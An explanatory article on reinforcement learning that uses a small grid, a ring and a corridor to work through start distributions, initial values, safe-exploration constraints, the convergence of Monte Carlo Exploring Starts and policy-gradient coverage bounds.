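# Initial states, initialisation and safe exploration in reinforcement learning

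## Start states, starting values and safety constraints explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. After each action, the environment produces a new situation and a numerical score. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, more recently, language models.

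The designer or the physical world sets the state in which each attempt starts, and the designer sets the estimates or behaviour that the agent has before it sees any data. Both affect how fast the agent learns, what it ends up learning and how much damage it does while learning. Starting practice next to a hazard can teach an agent to avoid the hazard, but this is only acceptable where a mistake does no real harm.

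### A grid with a goal and a pit

One small example is enough for all the definitions. It has six cells in two rows:

| B | C | D |
|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| **A** | **pit** | **goal** |

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and if it tries to move off the edge, it stays where it is. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10, entering the pit gives −10, and every other move gives 0.

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to choose its move, here the cell it occupies. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, require the state to include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The four moves are the *actions*, and the numbers the agent receives are the *rewards*. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run, which ends here in the pit or at the goal.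 The environment then resets to a *start state*, which may be fixed or drawn at random from a *start distribution*. The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process.

The agent's aim is a high *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the policy is to go up from A, right from B, right from C and down from D. Starting from A, the agent receives the reward of 10 on its fourth move, so the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

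The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. For the policy just described, V is 10 at D, 9 at C, 8.1 at B and 7.29 at A. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. At C, Q is 9 for moving right and −10 for moving down. An agent with accurate Q values can act without a map of the grid by picking the action with the largest Q value.

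### What the agent maximises

V gives one number per state, and ranking policies takes a single number. Yang (2023), in *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual choice, which averages V over the start distribution ρ:

J(π) = Σ ρ(s₀) V^π(s₀)

The policy above has J = 7.29 if every episode starts at A, and J ≈ 8.60 if episodes start at A, B, C and D equally often. The second value is higher only because the agent starts closer to the goal on average.

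The start distribution also determines which states the agent sees. The *discounted visitation distribution* measures this:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after t steps, given the policy and the start distribution, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of d sum to one. For episodes that start at A, d is 0.1 at A, 0.09 at B, 0.081 at C and 0.0729 at D. The remaining 0.6561 is at the goal, where by convention the agent stays forever with no further reward. Yang proves that J equals the expected reward under d, divided by 1 − γ. In the grid only D has a rewarding move, so J = 0.0729 × 10 / 0.1, which is 7.29 again.

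If every episode starts at D instead, the visitation is 0.1 at D, 0.9 at the goal and zero at A, B and C, so those episodes contain no information about what to do at A.

Sutton and Barto explain that a finite problem always has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state, so a different start distribution does not necessarily call for a different policy. An agent that can represent such a policy and gathers enough data everywhere should learn it wherever its episodes begin. The start distribution matters when the agent fails to meet either condition, or when the problem includes a safety constraint.

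### Two meanings of "initial"

Papers in this field use "initial" for two unrelated things. The start state is the state of the environment when an episode begins, while *initialisation* refers to the value estimates, policy or network weights the algorithm has before it sees any data.

The grid example shows the effects of the start state and initialisation separately. Suppose the agent begins at A with a policy that picks each of the four moves with equal probability. It reaches the goal in one episode out of eleven, on average, and ends in the pit in the other ten. Changing only the start state, from A to D, raises the chance of reaching the goal to seven in eleven. Changing only the initial policy, to one that goes up, right, right and down from A, means the agent never falls into the pit.

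A designer can adjust either the start distribution or the initialisation. Training can use a different start distribution from the task's own. A distribution that the designer or the algorithm picks for training is called a *restart distribution*. Sutton and Barto recommend putting prior knowledge about how to do a task in the initial policy or initial value function. The reward should express only what the designer wants done.

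Initial values can also steer exploration. *Optimistic initial values* are starting estimates set higher than any achievable return, for instance 20 for every action in the grid. Each action the agent tries then returns less than its estimate, so the agent lowers that estimate and moves on to an action it has not tried. In the grid, this can lead the agent to step into the pit.

### How the agent forms its estimates

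The simplest agents keep a table with one entry for each state or each pair of state and action. The grid needs sixteen Q values, one for each of four moves in each of four cells, and changing one does not affect the other fifteen. Tables are impractical when the state is a camera image or a chess position, because there are far too many possible states. The alternative is *function approximation*, which replaces the table with a formula, often a neural network, that has fewer adjustable parameters than there are states. Each update then affects many states, so the agent can generalise to states it has never visited, but frequently visited states can also distort the estimates for rare ones.

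Methods differ, too, in what they learn from. A Monte Carlo method waits until the episode ends and moves each estimate towards the return that actually followed. A *bootstrapping* method moves each estimate after a single step, towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Q-learning, a widely used example, applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

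where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Take the corresponding rule for V, start with every value at zero, set α to 0.5 and let the agent walk from A to the goal once. Monte Carlo raises all four cells, from 3.65 at A to 5 at D. One-step bootstrapping raises D to 5 and leaves the rest at zero, because the estimates they learned from were still zero.

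Bootstrapping has a compensating advantage, which is that episodes starting in one state can improve the value estimate for another state they never visit. Sutton and Barto describe eight episodes in another small problem. One goes from a first state to a second and ends with a total reward of 0. The other seven start in the second state, and six of those end with a reward of 1. Monte Carlo and bootstrapping both value the second state at 3/4. Monte Carlo values the first state at 0 because its only visit earned nothing. Bootstrapping, repeated over the same data until the estimates settle, values it at 3/4 because it led straight to the second state.

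*Policy gradient* methods directly adjust the policy's numerical parameters, taking small steps in the direction that they estimate, from sampled episodes, will raise J. In the simplest versions, each action has a preference score that goes up when the action does better than average and down when it does worse. The episodes provide no evidence about states they never reach. If every episode starts at A and the initial policy is random, ten episodes in eleven provide evidence only about falling.

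### Three senses of "bias"

A bias is a systematic error, one that does not average out. Writers on start states and initialisation use the word for at least three different errors.

One is a changed objective, where the algorithm maximises J correctly but for the wrong start distribution. Suppose the policy cannot tell C from D and has to make the same fixed move in both. If every training episode starts at D, moving down is best, with a return of 10. But if the real task starts at A, a policy that goes up, then right, then down ends in the pit with a return of −8.1. Bumping against the right-hand wall for ever would be better, with a return of 0.

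Another is a wrong limit, an error that remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose the agent has to store a single value for C and D, whose true values are 9 and 10. Under the good policy, Monte Carlo settles on 9.5 if every episode starts at A, and on 10 if every episode starts at D. Sutton and Barto show the same effect on a random walk over 1,000 states, in which every episode begins at state 500 and the agent stores one value per hundred states. In the leftmost group, the agent visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, so the group's estimate is skewed towards the value of state 100.

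The mildest effect of a starting value is to bias later estimates towards it. If an agent updates an estimate n times with a constant step size α, the initial value keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, that is about 35% after ten updates and 0.5% after fifty. An estimate that is a plain average of observed rewards loses its initial value at the first observation. Sutton and Barto describe methods with this bias as "biased by their initial estimates" and regard it as usually harmless and sometimes useful. These weights apply to averages of observed rewards. A bootstrapping agent also learns from other estimates, which contain their own initial values, so the influence can last longer.

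### Costs and constraints

So far, the only penalty for entering the pit has been a reward of −10, so a large enough prize could make the risk worth taking. Many researchers prefer to treat safety separately from reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, describes seven common ways to do so, all within a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a *cost* c(s, a), typically between 0 and 1, and a limit ξ to the ordinary problem. In the grid, the cost is 1 for a move into the pit and 0 for anything else. Two kinds of constraint matter most here.

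The *expected-cost constraint* limits the average total cost of an episode:

E [ Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

The factor γ_c discounts costs as γ discounts rewards. Without this discounting, a limit of ξ = 0.05 allows the agent to fall in one episode in twenty on average. The average is also taken over the start distribution, so whether a policy is acceptable depends on where its episodes begin. With a limit of 0.5, the random policy violates the constraint when it starts from A, where it falls with probability 10/11, but satisfies it when it starts from D, where that probability is 4/11.

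The *every-step constraint* allows no such averaging:

P [ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 at every step t

With ξ = 0, any policy with a chance of entering the pit violates the constraint. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict constraints usually give more safety and less reward. They also prove that if the agent tracks how much of its cost budget remains, keeping the total within budget with certainty is equivalent to never taking a step that costs more than the remainder. Similarly, a limit on the expected total is equivalent to a limit on the expected cost of each step, set at the budget expected to remain at that point. This limits only the average, so the agent could still fall into the pit in a given episode.

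### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

Neither formula specifies when the constraint has to hold. A policy can be safe when training ends even if there were many accidents during training. *Safe exploration* is stricter because it requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the final one (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026, *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*). Surveys of safe-learning methods therefore record guarantees during training separately from guarantees after convergence.

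An agent can learn a safe policy while behaving unsafely during training, as Sutton and Barto's Cliff Walking example shows on a larger grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent takes the action it rates best nine times in ten and otherwise moves at random. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Without the random moves, an agent following this path would never fall. With them, it keeps falling during training and earns less reward than it would with Sarsa, a related method that accounts for the random moves and learns a longer route away from the edge. But Sarsa is not safe exploration either, because with both methods the agent can learn about the cliff only by falling off it.

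This is why Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible for an agent that knows nothing about its environment. The agent needs some prior knowledge, such as a rough model of what its actions do, and it has to look more than one step ahead. Suppose C were a sheet of ice on which every move slid into the pit. An agent on C would not yet have violated a safety constraint, but it could no longer avoid violating one. Safe exploration methods therefore confine the agent to states and actions from which it can stay safe indefinitely, and try to enlarge that region as the agent collects data.

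### Who can reset the world

A *reset* puts the environment into a chosen state. This is usually easy in a simulator, where the program writes the numbers for cell C into memory and the episode begins at C. Sutton and Barto use resets to learn blackjack, dealing the opening cards so that every possible situation is equally likely to come first. Their method relies on *exploring starts*, which means that every state-action pair has a positive chance of beginning an episode. They add that an agent learning from real interaction cannot count on this condition.

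Physical systems allow much less choice of start state. Someone can reset a fallen pole to one standard state by standing it upright, but repeatedly putting a car into a skid at a chosen speed and angle is much harder, and from some states no return is possible. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a robot that has broken itself.

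Simulators also change the safety question, because a fall in simulation harms nobody. Yang and colleagues observe that safe exploration is unnecessary when a faithful simulator or a large stock of recorded data is available, but that a perfect simulator is rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. Yet their own analysis, which concerns learning in the real environment, assumes that an episode can begin in an arbitrary state, although nobody may end it early once it starts. That assumption is easy to meet in the grid, but on hardware someone has to place the machine at the edge of the pit and know beforehand that it can get away.

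## Proofs and counterexamples on random starting points

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest never learns whether it has underrated another. One remedy is to start each episode in a random state with a random first action, after which the agent follows its own estimates. Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this algorithm Monte Carlo Exploring Starts. People sometimes confuse it with optimistic initial values, which are a form of initialisation. Researchers have proved that the algorithm eventually finds the best policy under various conditions, but *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026) presents small problems in which it settles on a wrong answer.

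### The algorithm

The agent keeps a table with one Q value for each pair of state and action, and repeats four steps:

1. Build the *greedy policy*, which picks the action with the highest Q value in every state.
2. Draw a starting pair (s₀, a₀) at random, from a distribution that gives every pair a positive probability.
3. Take action a₀ in s₀, then follow the greedy policy until the episode ends.
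4. Work out the return G that followed a pair and average it into that pair's estimate: Q ← Q + (G − Q)/n, where n is the number of returns in the average so far.

Suppose the agent in the six-cell grid draws "up from A", and its greedy policy already leads from B through C and D to the goal. The textbook's *first-visit* version of the algorithm updates all four pairs, using the return from the first time each pair appeared. The *initial-visit* version updates only "up from A". This wastes data, but it makes the mathematics much easier because the designer controls exactly how often each pair gets an update.

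The 1/n in step 4 is the *sample-average* step size. Many proofs instead use a *scalar* step size, a single shrinking sequence shared by all pairs.

Even if every state-action pair has a positive probability of starting each episode, some pairs may never start one. For example, if the probability that episode k starts with a given pair is 1/(k + 2)², for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, there is a 50% chance that no episode ever starts with that pair. Oliviers and Vinnicombe therefore assume a fixed minimum probability for every pair, which they call strict exploring starts. Their counterexamples also satisfy this stronger condition.

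### Why convergence was an open question

Sutton and Barto called the convergence of this algorithm "one of the most fundamental open theoretical questions in reinforcement learning". The question is fundamental partly because the algorithm is so simple. Oliviers and Vinnicombe quote a 1999 passage in which Sutton wrote that it was hard to imagine a simpler method or one more likely to converge. He expected little progress on related, more complicated methods while this case stayed open.

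If the greedy policy ever stops changing, the averages converge to that policy's true Q values. A policy that is greedy with respect to its own true Q values is optimal, so the algorithm can fail only if the policy keeps switching forever.

Ruling out endless switching is the difficult half. The agent changes its policy after every episode, so each average mixes returns from many old policies. When two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change can also switch the greedy action and so change the returns the agent sees next. Q-learning avoids this problem because its one-step update depends smoothly on the estimates and shrinks their largest error on average. Tsitsiklis (2002), in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*, notes that such one-step bootstrapping converges even if the start states are chosen in an arbitrary order, provided that each occurs infinitely often. The Monte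 Carlo method can fail to converge with arbitrary starts, as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had already shown with a 1996 example.

### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Tsitsiklis proved convergence for discounted problems in which episodes start equally often from every state-action pair. The proof compares each estimate in the table with the value that a one-step look-ahead using the same table would give. If an estimate exceeds its look-ahead value, the excess shrinks with every update, apart from noise. Once no excess remains, the greedy policy's true values are at least as high as the estimates, and the estimates rise to the optimal values.

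This argument relies on moving every entry of the table by the same fraction. Averaging two tables and then looking ahead gives the same result as looking ahead in each and then averaging, but only if all entries use the same weights. If some states start more episodes than others, their entries move faster and this step of the proof fails. Tsitsiklis called the results "quite fragile" for this reason. The original proof also had a gap, because one of its comparison sequences started at a time that depended on the future of the process. Tsitsiklis (2020) repaired this gap eighteen years later in *Errata On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*.

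Unequal starts are manageable if their probabilities never change. Suppose state i starts a fixed share p(i) of episodes and the step size is 1/n, where n is the number of episodes that have started in i. After t episodes, n is about p(i)t, so the step size is about 1/(p(i)t). The state is updated with probability p(i), so its expected step size per episode is about 1/t. This is the same for every state because rarer states get proportionally larger updates.

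Liu (2020), in *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning with Monte Carlo Exploring Starts*, proved that this also works without discounting, as does dividing a scalar step size by p(i). Chen (2018), in *on the convergence of optimistic policy iteration for stochastic shortest path problem*, had already removed the discounting for problems in which every episode is certain to end. Liu also covers some problems where a bad policy could run forever, by adding a chance that the episode ends at each step. If that chance is small enough, the best policy for the altered problem is also best for the original. All of these results are for methods that update only the initial state or pair.

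Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, restrict the problem instead of the starts by requiring that an optimal policy never visits the same state twice in an episode. Blackjack meets this condition, as does every task without randomness in which optimal play reaches an end, including Cliff Walking and the six-cell grid. The first-visit version then converges with any starting frequencies for the state-action pairs, as long as each pair starts infinitely many episodes.

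The proof works backwards from the end of the episode, as the grid shows. At D, moving down always returns 10 and no other move can return more than 9, so the agent chooses correctly there once it has tried all four moves. From then on, moving right from C always returns 9. The average for that move may still include poor returns from before the agent learned what to do at D, but there are finitely many of these, and their effect on the average shrinks towards zero. The agent therefore settles permanently on the correct move at C, then at B, then at A. The induction needs an order in which to settle the states, and no such order exists in a problem where good play keeps revisiting the same states.

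Delattre and Fournier (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the first-visit version converges on problems of any shape when the discount factor γ is below 1/2. Few practical tasks meet this condition, since a reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of its value. In their proof, errors shrink by a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is below 1 only when γ is below 1/2. They also constructed a problem with one state and two actions where convergence fails for larger γ, but it uses step sizes that the first-visit algorithm would not produce. They believe the limit of 1/2 comes from their proof and not from the algorithm. Winnicki (2023), in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved convergence for a modified scheme with added look-ahead, which does not settle whether the plain algorithm converges.

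### Three states and a wrong answer

The 2026 counterexample has three states in a ring. In each state the agent can "move" to the next one for a reward of 1, or "stay" for no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and each action has a 10% chance of ending the episode. The best policy is to move every time.

Its value is easy to compute. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 because of discounting, and the agent survives to collect it with probability 0.9, so each further step multiplies the reward by 0.81. Moving for ever is worth

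1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

and staying once before moving for ever is worth 0.81 × 5.26 ≈ 4.26. (Without the random endings, moving for ever would be worth 10.)

Oliviers and Vinnicombe ran the initial-visit version with sample averages on this problem. From their chosen initial estimates, 99.6% of runs converged to a point where the estimated value of both actions was about 1.615 in all three states, so the agent could not tell the good action from the useless one. Its estimate for moving was less than a third of the true value. The other 0.4% of runs found the optimum.

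These runs use a start rule that depends on the agent's current estimates. Suppose the agent prefers to stay in state 1 and to move in states 2 and 3. Most episodes then start with a move from state 2 or state 3. A move from state 3 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1, where the agent stays and gets no further reward. The estimate for moving from state 3 therefore falls towards 1, until staying there looks better. Now the agent stays in both 1 and 3, and most episodes start with "stay" in state 1. They return 0, so that estimate falls until moving from state 1 looks better. The agent now prefers to stay only in state 3, which is the original situation shifted back by one state. After three such rounds, the agent's original preferences return.

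One episode in ten starts with a pair drawn uniformly instead of by the rule, so each of the six pairs always has at least a 1/60 chance of being the start. Randomness in the returns and starts often moves the agent to the optimal policy, under which all six pairs start episodes equally often. These equal starts should be enough to keep it there.

The policy then stops being optimal again because of the step sizes. During the cycle each state's "move" gets more updates than its "stay", so its count n is higher and its step size 1/n is smaller. Suppose that in some state the estimate for moving averages 2,000 returns, the estimate for staying averages 1,000, and both are near 1.615. While the policy is optimal, an average update raises the estimate for moving by (5.26 − 1.615)/2,000 ≈ 0.0018, and the estimate for staying by (4.26 − 1.615)/1,000 ≈ 0.0026. Although staying is worth less, its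 estimate rises faster and soon overtakes the estimate for moving. The agent then stops moving in that state, and the cycle resumes. The step sizes get smaller with each cycle, so the estimates approach the boundary where the two actions tie.

The failure here requires both unequal counts and changing start probabilities. With equal counts, the estimate for moving would pull ahead whenever the policy was optimal, and with fixed start probabilities, the 1/n step sizes would cancel those probabilities, as in Liu's proof. The cancellation fails because the counts record how often pairs started episodes under an earlier start rule.

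This start rule is contrived in its choice of states, but start rules that depend on the estimates are common, since any agent that usually starts with its preferred action has one. Earlier counterexamples needed a strong bias towards the action that looked worse, which a designer could avoid. In this one, the greedy action in each state gets at least as many updates as the other action. The rule also meets the textbook algorithm's only requirement, that every state-action pair have a positive probability of being chosen as the start.

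### The repair

Write the probability of starting with a pair as the probability of the state times the probability of the action given the state:

σ(s, a) = f(s) g(a | s)

Oliviers and Vinnicombe replace the 1/n step size with α/g(a | s), where α is a scalar step size. An action that rarely opens episodes in its state gets proportionally larger updates. The correction uses the current probability and not the historical count, so it stays right when the start rule changes. The expected change in an estimate is then

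f(s) g(a | s) × α/g(a | s) × [Q^π(s, a) − Q(s, a)] = α f(s) [Q^π(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

where Q^π is the true value under the current policy π. The factor g has cancelled, so all actions in a state approach their true values at the same rate. In the three-state ring, the estimate for moving now rises faster than the estimate for staying whenever the policy is optimal.

They prove that the initial-visit version with these step sizes converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof follows the policy instead of the estimates. Ignore the noise for a moment, write x for α f(s), and suppose that an update makes action b overtake the current greedy action a in some state. Then

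(1 − x) Q(b) + x Q^π(b) ≥ (1 − x) Q(a) + x Q^π(a)

Before the update a was greedy, so Q(a) was at least as large as Q(b). The inequality can then hold only if Q^π(b) is at least as large as Q^π(a), so b overtakes a only if it is at least as good under the current policy. By a classical theorem, switching to such actions never makes a policy worse. There are finitely many policies, so the improvements end at an optimal one. With unequal rates, x would differ between a and b, and a worse action could overtake a better one because its estimate moves faster, as "stay" does in the ring.

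Noise can still cause a bad switch. The rest of the proof shows that, late enough in training, each new policy has at least some fixed chance of leading to a better one or, if it is already optimal, of never being replaced. A short run of lucky updates opens a small gap between the greedy action and the truly worse ones. The average drift then widens the gap to a fixed size, and the remaining updates are too small to close it. A long enough unbroken run of improvements reaches the optimum, and the agent has unlimited attempts. The lower bound on the chance of success shrinks exponentially with the number of state-action pairs, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

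Earlier corrections divided by the full probability σ(s, a), which requires knowing how often every state starts an episode. The repair needs only g, which the designer usually sets. The companion paper, *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026), gives the full proof for the case in which the first action is uniform within each state. No correction is then necessary, and the states can start episodes at almost any frequencies. Oliviers and Vinnicombe give the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁵ positions but only tens of legal moves in each, so it is practical to draw moves uniformly but not positions. The theorem still requires a fixed minimum probability for every position, and no chess program could train long enough to start from all of them. It also assumes a table with one entry per state-action pair. Oliviers and Vinnicombe expect the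 result to extend to good enough function approximation but have not proved it, and Tsitsiklis saw little ground for optimism about that case.

### The first-visit version

The repair depends on controlling how often each state-action pair is updated. In the first-visit version, how often a pair is updated also depends on where the greedy policy goes after the start, which the designer does not know in advance. So there is no equivalent theorem for the textbook algorithm. The evidence that exploring starts are not enough for that algorithm comes from extensive computation on a larger ring.

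This ring has 13 states. Moving gives a reward of 1 and reaches the next state with probability about 0.51; otherwise the episode ends. Staying gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9999. Oliviers and Vinnicombe first removed the noise by replacing each return with its exact expected value and each count with its expected increase. Under a suitable start rule, the process then cycles endlessly through 26 policies, each of which takes the stay action in one or two states. The estimates for both actions approach 1.971, while the true value of moving is 2.050. Although the error is only 4%, the agent receives no reward in any state where the greedy policy stays. The noise-free process does not get stuck in a ring of three states. The cycle is fragile with four states and becomes steadily more robust from five upwards.

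They then put the noise back and simulated 40,000 runs of a billion episodes each. Each run began as if the agent had already averaged M returns for each "stay" and about twice as many for each "move", with M between 3,000 and 12,000. The share that escaped to the optimum was roughly (2,200/M)^5.4, or 19% at the lower end of the range and about one in 10,000 at the upper end. They continued a sample of the trapped runs to a trillion episodes, and none escaped. Eight more runs, started from M = 100,000, were also still trapped after a trillion episodes.

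This is strong evidence, but not proof, that some runs stay trapped forever. A proof that the first-visit version converges would have to show that noise always frees the agent eventually, even though escapes become rarer the later a run begins. The start rule in these runs also depends on the current estimates, as in the three-state ring. Wang and Ross settled some special cases with a fixed start distribution, as did Delattre and Fournier, but whether the first-visit version always converges from such a distribution remains open.

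It is also unclear how much the first-visit version gains from its extra updates. In a small test with a discount factor of 0.5, Oliviers and Vinnicombe found that it made 1.5 updates per episode on average, against one for the initial-visit version. From one set of initial estimates, the initial-visit runs had the best policy from the start and never left it, while the first-visit runs needed 43 updates on average to settle on it. From another set, the two versions needed about the same number of updates, 68 and 70.

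### Starting with fatal actions

All of these theorems require episodes to start infinitely often from every state-action pair, including pairs that destroy the agent. In the grid, two of the sixteen pairs lead into the pit: right from A and down from C. With uniform starts, one episode in eight begins with a fall, however good the policy has become. A designer can make these starts rarer but cannot eliminate them. If each pair keeps a minimum probability of one in a thousand, the agent falls on average at least twice per thousand episodes for as long as training continues. The repair also gives rare opening actions larger step sizes, so an unusual result from one of them changes the estimate a lot.

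In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a physical machine each such episode violates the constraint that must hold at every step. The designer could instead remove the fatal actions from the problem, and the theorems would apply to what is left. But the designer would need to know which actions are fatal before training starts.

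## Proofs on start states in policy-gradient learning

Policy-gradient methods usually keep some probability on every action, so they can retry an underrated action without needing exploring starts. But they still depend on start states, because they adjust the policy in each state in proportion to how often the current policy visits that state. If a good policy passes through states that a poor policy hardly ever reaches, learning can be extremely slow.

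### A corridor of twenty steps

Imagine a corridor with positions 1 to 20, where the agent can advance or quit. Quitting ends the episode with no reward. Advancing from position 20 reaches the goal and gives a reward of 1, so the best policy is always to advance.

A policy that picks each action half the time succeeds from the entrance with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. From position 20 it succeeds half the time, from position 19 a quarter of the time, and so on. If episodes start equally often at all twenty positions, the success rate is

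(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2²⁰) / 20 ≈ 0.05

so about one episode in twenty reaches the goal.

The formula for the gradient shows what this does to learning. If the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state, then

∂J/∂π(a | s) = d(s) Q^π(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where d is the visitation distribution of the current policy. Take γ = 0.9, the random policy and episodes that start at the entrance. At position 1, d is 0.1, but Q for advancing is only 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, because the agent still has nineteen more chances to quit. At position 20, Q for advancing is 1, but d is only 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The derivative comes to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ in both places, and at every position in between.

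Uniform starts raise d at position 20 to 0.009, which makes the derivative there about 350,000 times larger. The agent quickly learns to advance from position 20. That raises the value of advancing from position 19, and learning spreads back, one position at a time, to the entrance.

These figures are for the exact gradient. An agent that estimates the gradient from sampled episodes gets zero until its first success. Zero is very close to the true size of the gradient, but it gives the agent no direction to move in.

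### A more uniform restart distribution

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, drew attention to this difference between size and direction. In one of their examples, the states form a line and two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a random policy needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Reweighting data from a better policy to suit the current one does not help, because the weights would have to be exponentially large.

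Kakade and Langford's other example has only two states, i and j, and an initial policy that spends 80% of its time in i. As the agent learns to stay in i, it visits j less, which slows down learning in j. The share of time in j falls as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. Sampling noise did not cause the plateau, because they followed the exact gradient in tiny steps.

They traced the problem to the objective J, which averages V over the task's start distribution. J therefore barely changes when the policy improves in an unlikely state, even if good play requires that improvement. They proposed averaging V over a more uniform restart distribution μ instead, giving a different objective, J_μ.

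They assumed that the agent can begin episodes in states drawn from a distribution μ. This assumption is weaker than knowing how every action changes the state, but much stronger than having only one unbroken run of experience.

Their algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*, also changes the policy cautiously. It finds a policy π′ that usually picks the best-looking action, then mixes a little of it into the current policy:

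π_new = (1 − α) π + α π′

If the value estimates are off by up to ε, switching to π′ completely can lower the policy's value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ is 0.9. A small enough α raises J_μ whenever π′ is better on average over the states that the agent visits from μ, even if π′ is worse in some of them. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and R, where R is the largest possible reward, and the average improvement is A, a suitable α raises J_μ by at least A²/(8R). So there can be at most 8R²/A² improvements of this size, however many states the problem has.

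These proofs don't show how to choose the start-state distribution μ. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on training robots to manipulate objects, makes this point about the early theory before testing its own choice of start states.

### The mismatch coefficient

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure how well a restart distribution suits a task. They take an optimal policy, run it from the task's own start distribution ρ, and compare its visitation distribution d* with μ:

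M = max over s of d*(s) / μ(s)

This is the *mismatch coefficient*. In the corridor, the optimal policy has d* = 0.1 at position 1, 0.09 at position 2 and so on, down to 0.0135 at position 20. Uniform starts have μ = 0.05 everywhere, so the largest ratio is 0.1/0.05 = 2. If every episode starts at the entrance, μ is zero at position 2 and the coefficient is infinite. (The goal does not count, since the agent has no decision to make there.)

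Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that starting uniformly over all states keeps the distribution mismatch coefficient at or below the number of states. This bound is useful for a small corridor but not for chess, which has far too many states. Matching the start distribution μ to d*, the optimal policy's state-visitation distribution, could make the coefficient much smaller, but requires already knowing the optimal policy.

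The main theorem of Agarwal and colleagues concerns a policy stored as a table, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients of J_μ. After each step the algorithm moves the action probabilities to the nearest values that sum to one. It finds a policy within ε of the best possible, as measured from ρ, once the number of updates T satisfies

T > 64 γ |S| |A| M² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Training uses μ, but the guarantee applies to the real start distribution.

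M enters the proof when two different sets of weights have to be compared. Define the *advantage* A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. A lemma from Kakade and Langford's paper expresses the remaining shortfall in terms of advantages:

J_ρ(π*) − J_ρ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d*(s) Σ π*(a | s) A^π(s, a)

The shortfall weights each missed advantage by how often the *optimal* policy visits the state. The gradient of J_μ weights the same advantages by how often the *current* policy visits it, starting from μ. If the current policy rarely visits a state, a large missed advantage there hardly affects the gradient. Every episode visits its own start state, however, so the current policy's visitation is at least (1 − γ)μ(s). The two sets of weights therefore differ by a factor of at most M/(1 − γ), which gives

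shortfall ≤ M/(1 − γ) × (largest gain that the gradient predicts from any change of policy)

With a finite M, a small gradient therefore means that the policy is nearly optimal. M appears squared in the theorem because a larger M requires a proportionally smaller gradient, and the number of updates grows with the inverse square of the gradient's size. Xiao later proved a faster rate, with 1/ε in place of 1/ε² and one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ).

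These bounds are very loose. For the corridor with uniform starts and ε = 0.05, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues gives a bound of about four trillion updates, but a direct calculation with the same step size shows that fewer than five million are enough to get from the random policy to the optimal one. If every episode starts at the entrance, M is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound, but exact gradient ascent still reaches the optimal policy after about 780 million updates. The gap between uniform and entrance starts widens quickly as the corridor gets longer. With 40 steps, uniform starts need fewer than 90 million updates and entrance starts need about three quadrillion.

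### When the gradient vanishes

Agarwal and colleagues prove that any theorem of this kind needs a condition on coverage. Their example is a chain of H + 2 states with four actions, only one of which moves the agent towards a reward at the far end. Every episode starts at the near end, and γ is H/(H + 1). If the chain is long enough and the policy gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). When H = 600, the gradient's length is below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy's return is at least 75 below the optimum.

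Many higher derivatives are just as small when the chain is long, so standard techniques for escaping flat regions do not help either. The result covers only methods that treat a small gradient as a sign of success. Algorithms designed to explore unfamiliar states can solve the chain in a reasonable number of steps.

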